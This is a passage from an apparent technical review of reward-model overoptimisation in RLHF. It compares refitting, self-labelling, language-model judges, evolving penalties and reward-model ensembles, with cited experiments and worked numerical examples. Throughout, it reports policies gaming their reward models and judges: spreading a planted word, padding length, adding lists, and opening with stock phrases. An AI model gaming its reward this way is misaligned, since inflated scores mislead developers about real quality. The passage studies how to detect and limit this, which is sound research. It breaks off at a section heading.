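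Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested the recipe of keeping everything and restarting, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4.1 as the judge. They had trained the policy so that, on prompts containing "can you", its good replies tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. Between two otherwise similar replies, the judge preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. The reward model still learned to give higher scores to replies containing it, and in the first round the share of such replies rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

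The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds. It spread more slowly in the fourth, but the updates didn't hold it back substantially until the fifth. The policy's win rate against its starting point also rose more slowly in the fifth round. Updating eventually weakened the exploit, as Wolf and colleagues' results would suggest, but it took longer and sacrificed some quality.

The comparisons help to explain the delay. In 41% of the first 5,120, only the winning reply contained the word, while in 0.1% only the losing reply did. Each later round added 2,560 comparisons from a policy that used the word almost every time, so both replies usually contained it and the label gave no evidence about the word's value. If this held for all the new comparisons, the share of misleading ones would fall to 27% in the second round and 14% in the fifth, but none of the new labels would contradict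 the error. The new comparisons reduced the share of pairs that set a good reply against a poor one, which probably explains why the policy's quality also improved more slowly.

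## Updating the reward model without new human labels

Several methods update or replace the reward model without the delay and cost of new human comparisons. They differ mainly in what they use instead of human judgements of the new replies.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the comparisons they already have, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. This is called importance weighting, and it is a standard correction for covariate shift. Let ρ be the starting policy, which wrote the pairs, and π the current policy. A comparison on prompt x between a winning reply y₁ and a losing reply y₂ gets the weight

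w = [π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)] × [π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x)]

and the fit multiplies the loss on that comparison by w. Suppose the starting policy wrote the first reply 1% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and the current policy writes them 4% and 1% of the time. The weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so this comparison counts twice. If both replies had become half as likely, it would count a quarter.

With unlimited data, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. In the straight-line example, suppose the policy has moved into the upper half of the data, between 0.5 and 1. The weighting removes the lower half from the fit, and the line's slope falls from 3 to 2.5, which is the slope of the true curve at 0.75. But if the policy has moved to between 2 and 3, the old data has no measurements there to reweight.

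A language model gives every reply at least a tiny probability, so the weight is always defined. But when the two policies barely overlap, a few comparisons get very large weights and the fit depends almost entirely on them. As a rule of thumb, n weighted comparisons are equivalent to about n / C² ordinary ones, where C is the coverage number in Huang and colleagues' analysis. C is squared because each comparison contains two replies. At a KL divergence of 4, C is at least 55, so the 278,496 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues used would be equivalent to fewer than 100 ordinary ones.

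They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in all their language experiments. A pair that has become a million times as likely then counts only about 1.4% more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed. The ratios for whole replies can be far larger than a million, because each is a product over every word, but the flattened weights stay fairly close to 1. This makes the fit stable but removes most of the correction.

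### How well reweighting works

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot replies. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. They trained the policy in stages of 100,000 practice replies and did a weighted refit of the reward model before each stage except the first. The table shows the percentage of the policy's replies that the gold model preferred to a reference reply.

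| Task and policy | Frozen reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs and the others show one run each. The gains on chat are much smaller than those on summaries. In a longer test on summaries, again a single run with the 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 59.7% with standard training. It was 68.6% with two stages, 71.7% with three and 74.4% with four, but only slightly higher, at 74.9%, with five.

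These results are better evidence for the whole method than for reweighting itself, because Ackermann and colleagues also changed the reference policy in the KL penalty at each refit, from the starting policy to the policy at the end of the previous stage. When they changed only the reference and kept the original reward model, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain from three stages. These were single runs too, and the three repeated runs in the table's first row had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. Their ablations did not include a refit with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting.

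In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, refitting the reward model every 100,000 replies gave a higher final gold score than refitting more often, and a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. They attribute this to the value function, which they reset at every refit and which then stays inaccurate for roughly 20,000 replies. With a refit every 10,000 replies, the policy never trains with an accurate value function. They add that frequent refits could still help when the policy can train only briefly. The finding therefore concerns the disruption from switching reward models, and doesn't suggest that using an outdated one is harmless.

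Refitting the reward model took 52 minutes on eight GPUs, while each stage of policy training took 169 minutes. The developer also has to know how likely the starting policy was to write each old reply, which rules out many downloaded data sets.

### Letting the reward model label new replies

Another approach is to sample new replies from the current policy and have a model label them. *West-of-N* (2024) describes a simple version, in which an existing preference model picks the better of two new replies. A new reward model then trains on these labels and the human ones.

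A reward model can't correct its own mistakes by training on its own labels. Suppose it wrongly scores a needlessly apologetic reply 1 point above a plain one. A person would usually pick the plain reply, and training on that label would push the two scores together with a gradient of size 0.73. If the reward model supplies the label, it marks the apologetic reply as better, and training pushes the scores further apart with a gradient of size 0.27. Self-labelling can still help if the model is usually right, because it makes correct rankings more confident and extends them to new replies.

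*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the current policy's replies to a prompt. Replies that score well above this average become positive examples, and those well below it become negative ones. The method leaves out replies close to the average, especially early in training, because their labels are least reliable. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length, compared with 51.7% before.

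Wang and colleagues argue that policy training helps the reward model by producing replies that expose its weaknesses. Their proof assumes that the reward model's loss responds to these weaknesses. But the loss depends on the reward model's own scores, so a reply that the model confidently overrates counts as a good example. The assumption is therefore most doubtful for confident overrating, the error that a policy is most likely to exploit.

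*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) gets preference labels from agreement between replies. The trained policy writes ten replies to each instruction, and a smaller language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, its highest-scoring reply is labeled as preferred and a random reply from outside the group as rejected. The reward model trains on these pairs and the human comparisons, and the policy then trains again from its original weights.

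With 7-billion-parameter models, the method raised the win rate against a reference model from 46.8% to 50.2% according to a simulated judge, and from 55.1% to 57.4% according to human judges. Each figure comes from 805 instructions and has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the human result could be due to chance. A second version, which makes no labels, trains the reward model to represent what two replies to the same instruction have in common and to discard the rest. Its gains were slightly smaller.

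Ackermann and colleagues' own implementation of the first version did worse than standard training in three of four tests. On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter policy, it averaged 57.1% over three runs, against 62.9% for standard training, and its results varied much more between runs.

Agreement among replies is a reasonable sign of quality when a question has one right answer and the policy usually finds it. It is a weaker sign for a poem or a piece of advice. It can also mislead once exploitation has made the replies less varied. For example, if eight of ten replies make the same empty promise, a reply that makes it will be preferred over one that doesn't.

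### Using the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text of a reply. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. In the policy's deeper layers, they were more similar for two replies with the same preference label than for two with different labels, so they carry some information about what people like. They also change as the policy trains.

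R2M adds a small module that picks out relevant information from the policy's last layer and combines it with the reward model's summary of the reply. The module's influence starts small and grows during training. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt as winner and loser, and trains only the new module and the final scoring layer on these pairs. Late in training, replies become so alike that the reward model hardly distinguishes them, so R2M adds a loss term that widens the gaps between scores.

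With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% with a frozen reward model to 34.5%. In the summarisation test, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The AlpacaEval win rate fell to 25.4% when the module received random noise instead of the hidden states, and to 24.4% when it received the hidden states but was not trained. The hidden states therefore contain useful information, but the reward model has to be trained to use it.

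Another comparison shows the risk of self-labelling. One version updated only the scoring layer, using the reward model's own labels and no hidden states. It scored 31.0% on AlpacaEval, slightly better than the frozen model, but only 66.9% on summaries, more than 8 points below the frozen model.

R2M's labels also come from its own scores. Hidden states can give the reward model information about how the policy has changed, but not about whether people like the result. If responses with needless apologies score highest, R2M labels them as preferred. The paper also reports that the policy earned higher rewards and moved further from its starting point, and presents this as evidence of effective training. But the reward model changed during the run, and its loss favours larger gaps between scores, so the higher rewards are weak evidence of improvement. The benchmark results are better evidence,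 although they come from trained policies and don't show how long the benefit would last with more training.

### A general language model as the judge

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, avoid fitting a reward model at all. To escape lag, which they call staleness, they have a general language model score each new reply directly. The judge reads instructions and rates the reply from 1 to 10. The method uses the probability that the judge gives to each rating:

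score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The method then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1.

On summaries, human annotators preferred the policy trained on the small judge's direct scores to the starting policy 74% of the time. When the same judge instead labelled comparisons for an ordinary reward model, annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 68% of the time. In a side-by-side comparison of the two trained policies, annotators chose the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring does better because it avoids both staleness and the errors that come from training one model to imitate another. Their experiment changes both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

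Direct scoring removes the lag because the judge wasn't fitted to replies from an early version of the policy. Its instructions apply to any reply, and its training covered far more kinds of text than a typical set of comparisons. But the judge is also frozen, so if it overrates confident nonsense, it will keep doing so however often the policy writes it, with no new labels to correct the error.

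An AI judge's errors can be large. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of model as judges of paired summaries. The largest agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. People agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such pairs. The direct scoring experiments used the smallest model to save compute, since the judge has to read every reply generated during training. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify a judge's biases, and they recommend using trained human experts in fields such as medicine and law.

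*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also finds that policies trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit language models that judge maths answers without examples or extra training, even on school-level problems.

A judge that reasons before it answers may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from the judge it trained on. Scores from a much larger judge showed severe exploitation in the policies trained on judges that did not reason. For the policies trained on reasoning judges, the larger judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Those policies may have become much better at that point, or they may have found a style that both judges overrate, and checking with another language model can't settle which.

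### Penalties written during training

A language model can also watch for exploits while a fitted reward model continues to provide most of the reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a system called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores. It looks for undesirable habits among the replies that scored above average for their prompt, because training is making those more common. It can then write one new penalty, provided that it finds the habit in replies to at least two prompts. A smaller, faster model checks every practice reply against the current list. The reward is

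R = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the reply triggers

so a reply that scores 1.2 and triggers two penalties receives 0.2. Dynalize drops a penalty when no reply in a batch triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues tested it on short stories and on mental health counselling, where they used a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task.

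| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. With penalties, quality rose higher and fell less. The model that wrote the penalties also scored the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but the advantage was just as large when a different model scored it.

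To train the reward model against these exploits, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score and triggered no penalty, while the rejected reply triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and refitted the reward model. A new policy exploited the refitted model too, mostly in different ways. Accuracy on test comparisons was 78.5% before refitting and 78.6% after, so it did not reveal either the old exploits or the new ones.

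Dynalize reacts faster than a refit, but it can't act until a habit appears in several replies. Until a penalty covered it, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it did without Dynalize. The system also relies on the language model to judge what is undesirable. That model can easily spot a repeated opening, but it may miss bad advice that sounds sensible.

### Refitting on current samples in video generation

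The problem develops faster in video generators. Many start from random noise and remove it in steps, and some reward models save time by scoring the unfinished, compressed video. Training can then adjust the generator directly along the reward model's gradient, which shows how each small change would affect the score. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) used a frozen reward model of this kind to train a generator. Over 1,000 updates, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of how many videos contain real movement fell from 68 to 28.

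Their method, CoRe, updates the reward model's scoring layers up to ten times for every update of the generator, each time on newly generated samples. Nobody judges these samples. The supervision comes from VideoDPO, an existing data set in which each prompt has a preferred and a less preferred video. Su and colleagues do not say who or what labelled these pairs. If s is the reward model's score, the loss for one prompt is

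log(1 + exp(s(generated) − s(preferred))) + 0.5 × log(1 + exp(s(less preferred) − s(preferred)))

The second term is an ordinary comparison from the data set. The first always treats the generator's sample as the loser, however good it is. This quickly lowers the reward for any new artefact that sets generated videos apart. But it also lowers the reward for any new strength, so the label becomes less accurate as the generator approaches the quality of the preferred videos.

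Continual refitting was not enough by itself. The generator collapsed in two runs even though the reward model was almost never out of date. In one run, without CoRe's other safeguards, the movement measure rose to 90 by step 300 and then fell to 19 by step 750, when most videos were nearly still. In the other, with a higher learning rate, it fell from 84 to 17 within 100 steps.

CoRe therefore also limits how much reward the generator can gain. A sample earns nothing more once it scores as high as the preferred video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of the generator's updates. Two further terms keep the generator close to the videos in the data set. With these safeguards, the movement measure was still above 80 at step 600. The slower run without them had not yet collapsed at step 400 and was next measured at step 750, so a test at step 600 can't rule out a later collapse. Keeping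 the generator close to the data set also makes it hard for the generator to produce better videos than the data set contains.

### What new information each method adds

Suppose a policy has started to apologise needlessly, and none of the old comparisons contains a needless apology. The table shows what information each method would have to work with. CoRe has only been tested on video, so its row shows how the same rule would apply to text.

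| Method | New information about current replies | Likely effect on needless apologies |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting (Ackermann and colleagues) | None | None, since there is no relevant pair to reweight |
| Agreement between replies (Lang and colleagues) | Which replies share a meaning | May reward them once most replies apologise |
| Scores relative to the average (Wang and colleagues) | The replies, but no outside judgement | Reinforces them if they already score highly |
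| R2M | The replies and the policy's hidden states | Reinforces them if they already score highly |
| Direct scoring (Lee and colleagues) | A general language model's opinion | Discourages them if the judge dislikes them |
| Penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | A language model's opinion of repeated habits | Discourages them after they have spread |
| CoRe (Su and colleagues) | The replies, all assumed to be worse than preferred ones | Discourages them, along with any new good habit |

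Of the methods in this section, only direct scoring and written penalties add an outside judgment of the policy's current behavior, so they are the better choice against exploits that the old comparisons don't cover. Their value depends on how well the language model's judgments match people's. A developer can check this with far fewer labels than a refit needs. If people compare 300 pairs of current replies and the language model matches 70% of their choices, the standard error of that rate is about 2.6 percentage points.

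## Using an ensemble of reward models

A single reward model's score doesn't show whether the model is extrapolating. A reply may score highly because people liked many similar replies, or because of an accident of training. To help distinguish these cases, a developer can train several reward models separately and use them together as an ensemble. A reply that people like should score well with all of them, while an accident will often affect only one. The developer can use disagreement between the models to make the reward more conservative, or to decide which replies people should compare next.

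### Why the models agree near their data

Reward models trained separately from different random starting weights give similar scores to replies like those that people compared, but their scores for unfamiliar replies depend much more on chance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect with 25 reward models for each task and size. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one over another based on accuracy. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The reward models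 disagreed more as a policy trained, especially under a weak KL penalty.

Disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal every error. In the earlier example, the true reward is 4a − a² and all the data lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer fits many quadratic curves, each to its own set of 100 evenly spaced measurements with noise of standard deviation 1. Between 0 and 1, a curve typically differs from the average curve by about 0.17. At 4.5 it differs by about 21, which is a clear warning. If the developer fits straight lines instead, a line typically differs from the average line by about 0.14 within the data and by only 1.4 at 4.5. Yet the lines overrate the behaviour at 4.5 by 16 on average. They share this error because no straight line can follow the bend in the true reward.

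*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a similar result for policies trained on the average score of n reward models. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would get by training on the average of every reward model the fitting procedure could produce. The ensemble removes the harm completely if that average equals the true reward, but if the average is biased, the policy still trains on the bias.

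Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. However, the bound also contains a factor that can be as large as

exp(2M / β) / β

where M is the largest score and β the strength of the KL penalty. If M is 2, this is about 55 when β is 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, the guarantee is useless for any ensemble that a developer could afford, although the actual gap may be far smaller.

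### Three ways to combine the scores

Let r₁ to rₖ be the scores that k reward models give to the same reply. The mean score is

(r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

and the worst-case score is the lowest of the k scores. The variance-penalised score is

mean − w × variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and w sets how much disagreement costs. The table applies these rules, with w at 0.5, to an ensemble of four.

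| Reply | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 2.00 |
| B | 6.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 2.30 | 1.0 | 4.57 | 0.02 |
| C | 1.5, 5.0, 4.0, 3.5 | 3.50 | 1.5 | 1.63 | 2.69 |

A policy trained on the mean would learn to prefer B to A, because one extreme score outweighs the other three. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank A above B. But the minimum also ranks A above C, even though three of the four models score C much higher, so a single low score can block a real improvement. The variance penalty still ranks C above A.

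Now suppose that all four models overrate B and score it 6.0, 5.8, 6.1 and 5.9. Its mean is 5.95, its minimum is 5.8 and its variance-penalised score is 5.94. Every rule ranks B higher, and a larger w would hardly change this because the four scores are so close.

The right value of w depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same w then penalises disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores. They also tried the median score, which is 1.1 for B.

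The minimum and the median again require a shared zero point, and each model's zero can differ from one prompt to the next. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the loss for each comparison, proportional to

(r(winner) + r(loser))²

This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero without fixing the gap between them.

### How well cautious scores worked

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three rules against a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The main ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each. All five trained on the same 46,000 comparisons and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer. Christiano and colleagues had instead trained each of their models on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement.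 That makes the models more varied, but each one trains on fewer distinct comparisons. Coste and colleagues used all the data for every model because smaller training sets made the individual models worse.

The experiments were run once with correct labels and once with 25% of the labels swapped, to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 replies per prompt. With this method, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. Neither the minimum nor the variance-penalised score led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

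The ensembles worked less well with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. With a penalty of 0.01, they stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the policy's gold score considerably. One likely reason reinforcement learning was harder to control is that it can move the policy further. Picking the best of 12,500 replies gives a KL divergence of only about 8.4, while some of the reinforcement learning runs passed 150, though the two figures were estimated differently.

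Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed about the policy's replies. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised score. The policy trained on the mean was apparently finding replies that one model overrated. An ensemble of four did noticeably better than an ensemble of three, and a fifth model added little.

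Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and found less difference between the rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it. They selected from at most 64 replies, so their policies had far fewer chances to find a reply that a single model greatly overrated. Coste and colleagues added random label errors, which may also favour the cautious rules.

### Errors that all the models share

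The pretraining seed mattered more than the rule. For summaries selected from 64 candidates by the largest models, Eisenstein and colleagues report win rates over the starting policy of 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, exploitation was most common with single reward models and rarest with separately pretrained ensembles. Models from the same pretraining tended to overrate the same replies, and this persisted as they grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

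Policies still found some exploits when the ensemble's reward models were pretrained separately. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained a list. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% with the ensemble and with each of three of its five members. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances for error.

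They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well where the reward models give replies similar scores, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same way. Pretraining the models separately changes the random seed and the exact sample of text, but not the kind of text, the design of the network or the human comparisons, so the models can still learn the same shortcut.

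The model used to evaluate the policies can also reward the same shortcut. Eisenstein and colleagues found less exploitation when they scored the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons than when they used a general language model not trained on them. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model throughout, which may partly explain their more optimistic conclusion.

Both sets of experiments are three years old, and their largest reward models had 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the reward models Nie and colleagues used at Meta. A larger reward model may make fewer chance errors but still learn the same errors from the comparisons. If so, an ensemble of large models would have less chance error to remove, and its members would share more of the error that remained.

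### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring each of the policy's replies with an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the memory and compute of scoring it with one. Pretraining each model separately takes far more compute. Several methods are designed to keep the benefit of an ensemble while using less memory and compute.

The reward models in an ensemble can share most of their network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three scoring layers on a single network of 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of the three scores. Each scoring layer adds only a few thousand weights. Over three random seeds, policies trained this way reached gold scores similar to those of policies trained on three complete reward models, and both kept more of their gold score than a policy trained on one reward model. Training the shared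 network also took one pass over the comparisons instead of three.

This saving makes the ensemble less varied. All the scoring layers use the same internal representation of the reply, so if that representation doesn't distinguish a useful list from a pointless one, none of the layers can. Ahmed and colleagues mention earlier work on summarization in which disagreement among such layers was only weakly related to the reward model's error. They suspect that disagreement was more useful in their own work because their data contained more open-ended questions.

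Another low-compute option is to average the models' weights into a single network, as Wolf and colleagues did with reward models from successive rounds. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained network with different learning rates and data orders, then averaged their weights. Starting from the same pretrained network keeps the weights close enough that the averaged network is at least as accurate as its members are on average, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

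With clean labels, weight averaging was about as accurate as averaging the two models' scores. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, weight averaging fitted fewer of the wrong labels and did better on unfamiliar summaries. They explain this with a simplified network in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². For a feature that 90% of runs learn, the factor is 0.9 with score averaging and 0.81 with weight averaging. For a quirk that only 20% learn, the factors are 0.2 and 0.04. Weight averaging therefore suppresses quirks that few runs learn much more strongly than features that most runs learn.

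A policy trained on the averaged network won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model, as judged by the larger language model that had supplied the training labels. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise the peak. To save compute, Ramé and colleagues tested ordinary score averaging with only two models. Weight averaging did better even when it also used only two.

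But a feature that every run learns has a p of 1 and keeps its full weight, whether or not people value it. Hahm and colleagues found that a bias shared by all the reward models still spread through the policy when they averaged the models' weights. Weight averaging also requires the models to share pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining makes models overrate the same replies. Because averaging leaves only one score, the developer can no longer take the minimum score, penalise variance between scores or see where the original models disagreed.

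### Choosing what to label next

Disagreement between the reward models can also help developers choose which comparisons people should label. In the example with four reward models, suppose a developer is deciding whether to have people compare A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model gives A a 2% chance of winning, and the others give it between 67% and 75%. The variance of these probabilities is about 0.09. A label in favour of A would strongly correct the first model, because it gave A such a low probability.

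The variance of the models' predictions distinguishes pairs of about equally good replies from pairs on which the models disagree, which a single reward model can't do. If all four models give the first reply a 50% chance of being preferred, the two replies are probably about equally good, and the label would be close to random. If two models give it a 10% chance and two give it 90%, the average is also 50%, but a label would show which models are wrong. The variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second.

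Early attempts to choose comparisons by ensemble disagreement had poor results. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs of clips for each comparison they needed, and showed raters the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation to choosing the most informative question, and in some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random selection in Atari, and training the extra models slowed down the updates, so they went back to choosing clips at random.

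Asghari and colleagues got a very different result in 2026. In one arm of their experiment, called information-directed exploration, the current policy writes 16 replies to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the winner of each pair, and the simulated judge compares the pair on which the predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched the win rate that offline updating reached with 200,000. A fitted curve suggests that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

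Part of the tenfold saving comes from the fresh labels, so the effect of how pairs were chosen is easier to judge against the online arm, which also used fresh labels but picked its pairs at random. The exploration arm's win rates were clearly higher than the online arm's. The exploration arm also used a slightly larger scoring network, but Asghari and colleagues report that this change didn't help the other arms.

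Asghari and colleagues give an example of what the method selects. The prompt asks whether a remark about water in vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of replies with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are too similar for a judge to compare usefully. The pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral". This example was produced with the ensemble's initial weights, before it had learned from any comparison. At that stage, the disagreement can only reflect how differently the pretrained network represents the two replies, so the method begins by selecting for variety.

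### What changed between the failures and the success

No experiment has isolated the reason, but several differences are likely to matter.

A variance estimate from three models is very noisy. If the predictions were normally distributed, the estimate would typically be off by about 100% of the true variance with three models, and by about 14% with 100. Christiano and colleagues used the three-model estimate to select the top tenth of their candidate pairs, so many of those pairs probably ranked that high by chance.

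Asghari and colleagues also designed the ensemble so that its members would stay different during training. Each member's score is the sum of the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns. Suppose the fixed network gives a reply 0.8 in one member and −0.5 in another, while the comparisons imply a score of 1. The learning networks then settle at 0.2 and 1.5, and the two members agree. On replies unlike any in the comparisons, the learning networks haven't been trained to cancel the fixed ones, so the members continue to disagree. The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only because of their starting weights and data.

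The two studies also distributed their labels differently. Christiano and colleagues chose from a pool of clips taken from throughout the policy's play, so a few odd situations could use up a large share of the labels. Asghari and colleagues chose within each prompt, so every prompt got exactly one comparison and the selection changed only which two replies the judge saw.

Finally, the ensemble required little enough computation that it didn't delay the updates. Its 100 members share one network of about nine billion parameters and together add well under 5% to its size. That network had learned from a great deal of text before training on comparisons began, whereas the game reward models started with little ability to interpret the screen. Disagreement among small networks is more likely to reflect something meaningful when their input is already meaningful.

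The simulated judge applies the same standard to every pair, however unusual. Human labellers may find the most informative pairs tiring or confusing, so the saving could be smaller with them.

Choosing pairs by disagreement can also miss exploits that every model overrates. If all four models overrate B as before, each gives A about a 2% chance of being preferred, so the variance is almost zero and the method skips a pair that would have exposed the error. To catch such exploits, a developer can reserve some labels for random pairs. Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 comparisons use random pairs, and 5% of the policy's replies contain an exploit that every model overrates. About 190 of those pairs will have the exploit in exactly one reply, which gives people a fair number of chances to reject it.

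### Whether an ensemble can replace updates

A cautious score discourages the policy from unfamiliar behaviour, but it adds no information about what people would think of that behaviour. In the example with quadratic curves, suppose the policy trains on the variance-penalised score with w at 0.5. With enough curves, their average is close to the true reward, but the penalty grows quickly outside the data, so the score peaks at about 1.3, where the true reward is about 3.5. The policy avoids harm but stops short of the best behaviour, at 2, where the true reward is 4. New measurements around 1.3 would reduce the disagreement between the curves just beyond that point and let the policy continue towards 2.

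With straight lines, the same penalty doesn't stop the policy until 25.5, where the true reward is about −548. The lines agree so closely that the penalty takes a very long time to outweigh their shared slope. An ensemble can't replace updates in either case, but the developer can safely delay them with the curves, whereas every delay makes things worse with the lines.

The language-model experiments with cautious scores or averaged weights don't show how long a developer can wait before updating the reward model. Coste, Eisenstein and Ramé and their colleagues all trained policies on frozen reward models, and Coste and colleagues leave the effect of ensembles under regular retraining as an open question. Their results suggest that these methods let a policy move further before it needs new labels. Policies trained with an ensemble needed a much weaker KL penalty, and the best policies that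 Ramé and colleagues trained on averaged networks were further from the starting policy than those trained on a single reward model. In McKinney and colleagues' grid world, averaging five reward models removed the failures of new policies, which also suggests that updates can be less frequent.

Asghari and colleagues updated the reward model after every batch, so the large saving in labels they report does not support updating less often. They describe using the ensemble only to choose pairs for people to compare, not to compute a cautious score. A developer could use the same models for both, lowering the reward where the models disagree until people have compared some of those replies.

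Continuing to train without an update as long as the reward models agree is risky with a variance penalty, because the penalty trains the policy to write replies on which the models agree. Low disagreement may mean that the policy's replies are still close to those in the comparisons, or that the policy has found an error all the models share. A developer who uses an ensemble can raise the limit on how far the policy moves between updates if tests on new comparisons support it, but should still set a maximum interval between label requests.

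## Limiting the optimisation between updates and detecting exploitation

Between updates, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, however frequent the updates are. The developer has to decide how far to let the policy move in that time, and needs a way to detect when it has moved too far. The most detailed measurements come from simulated experiments by Gao and colleagues, who tracked a gold reward model's score while a policy optimised a smaller, frozen reward model.

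### Where the true reward peaks

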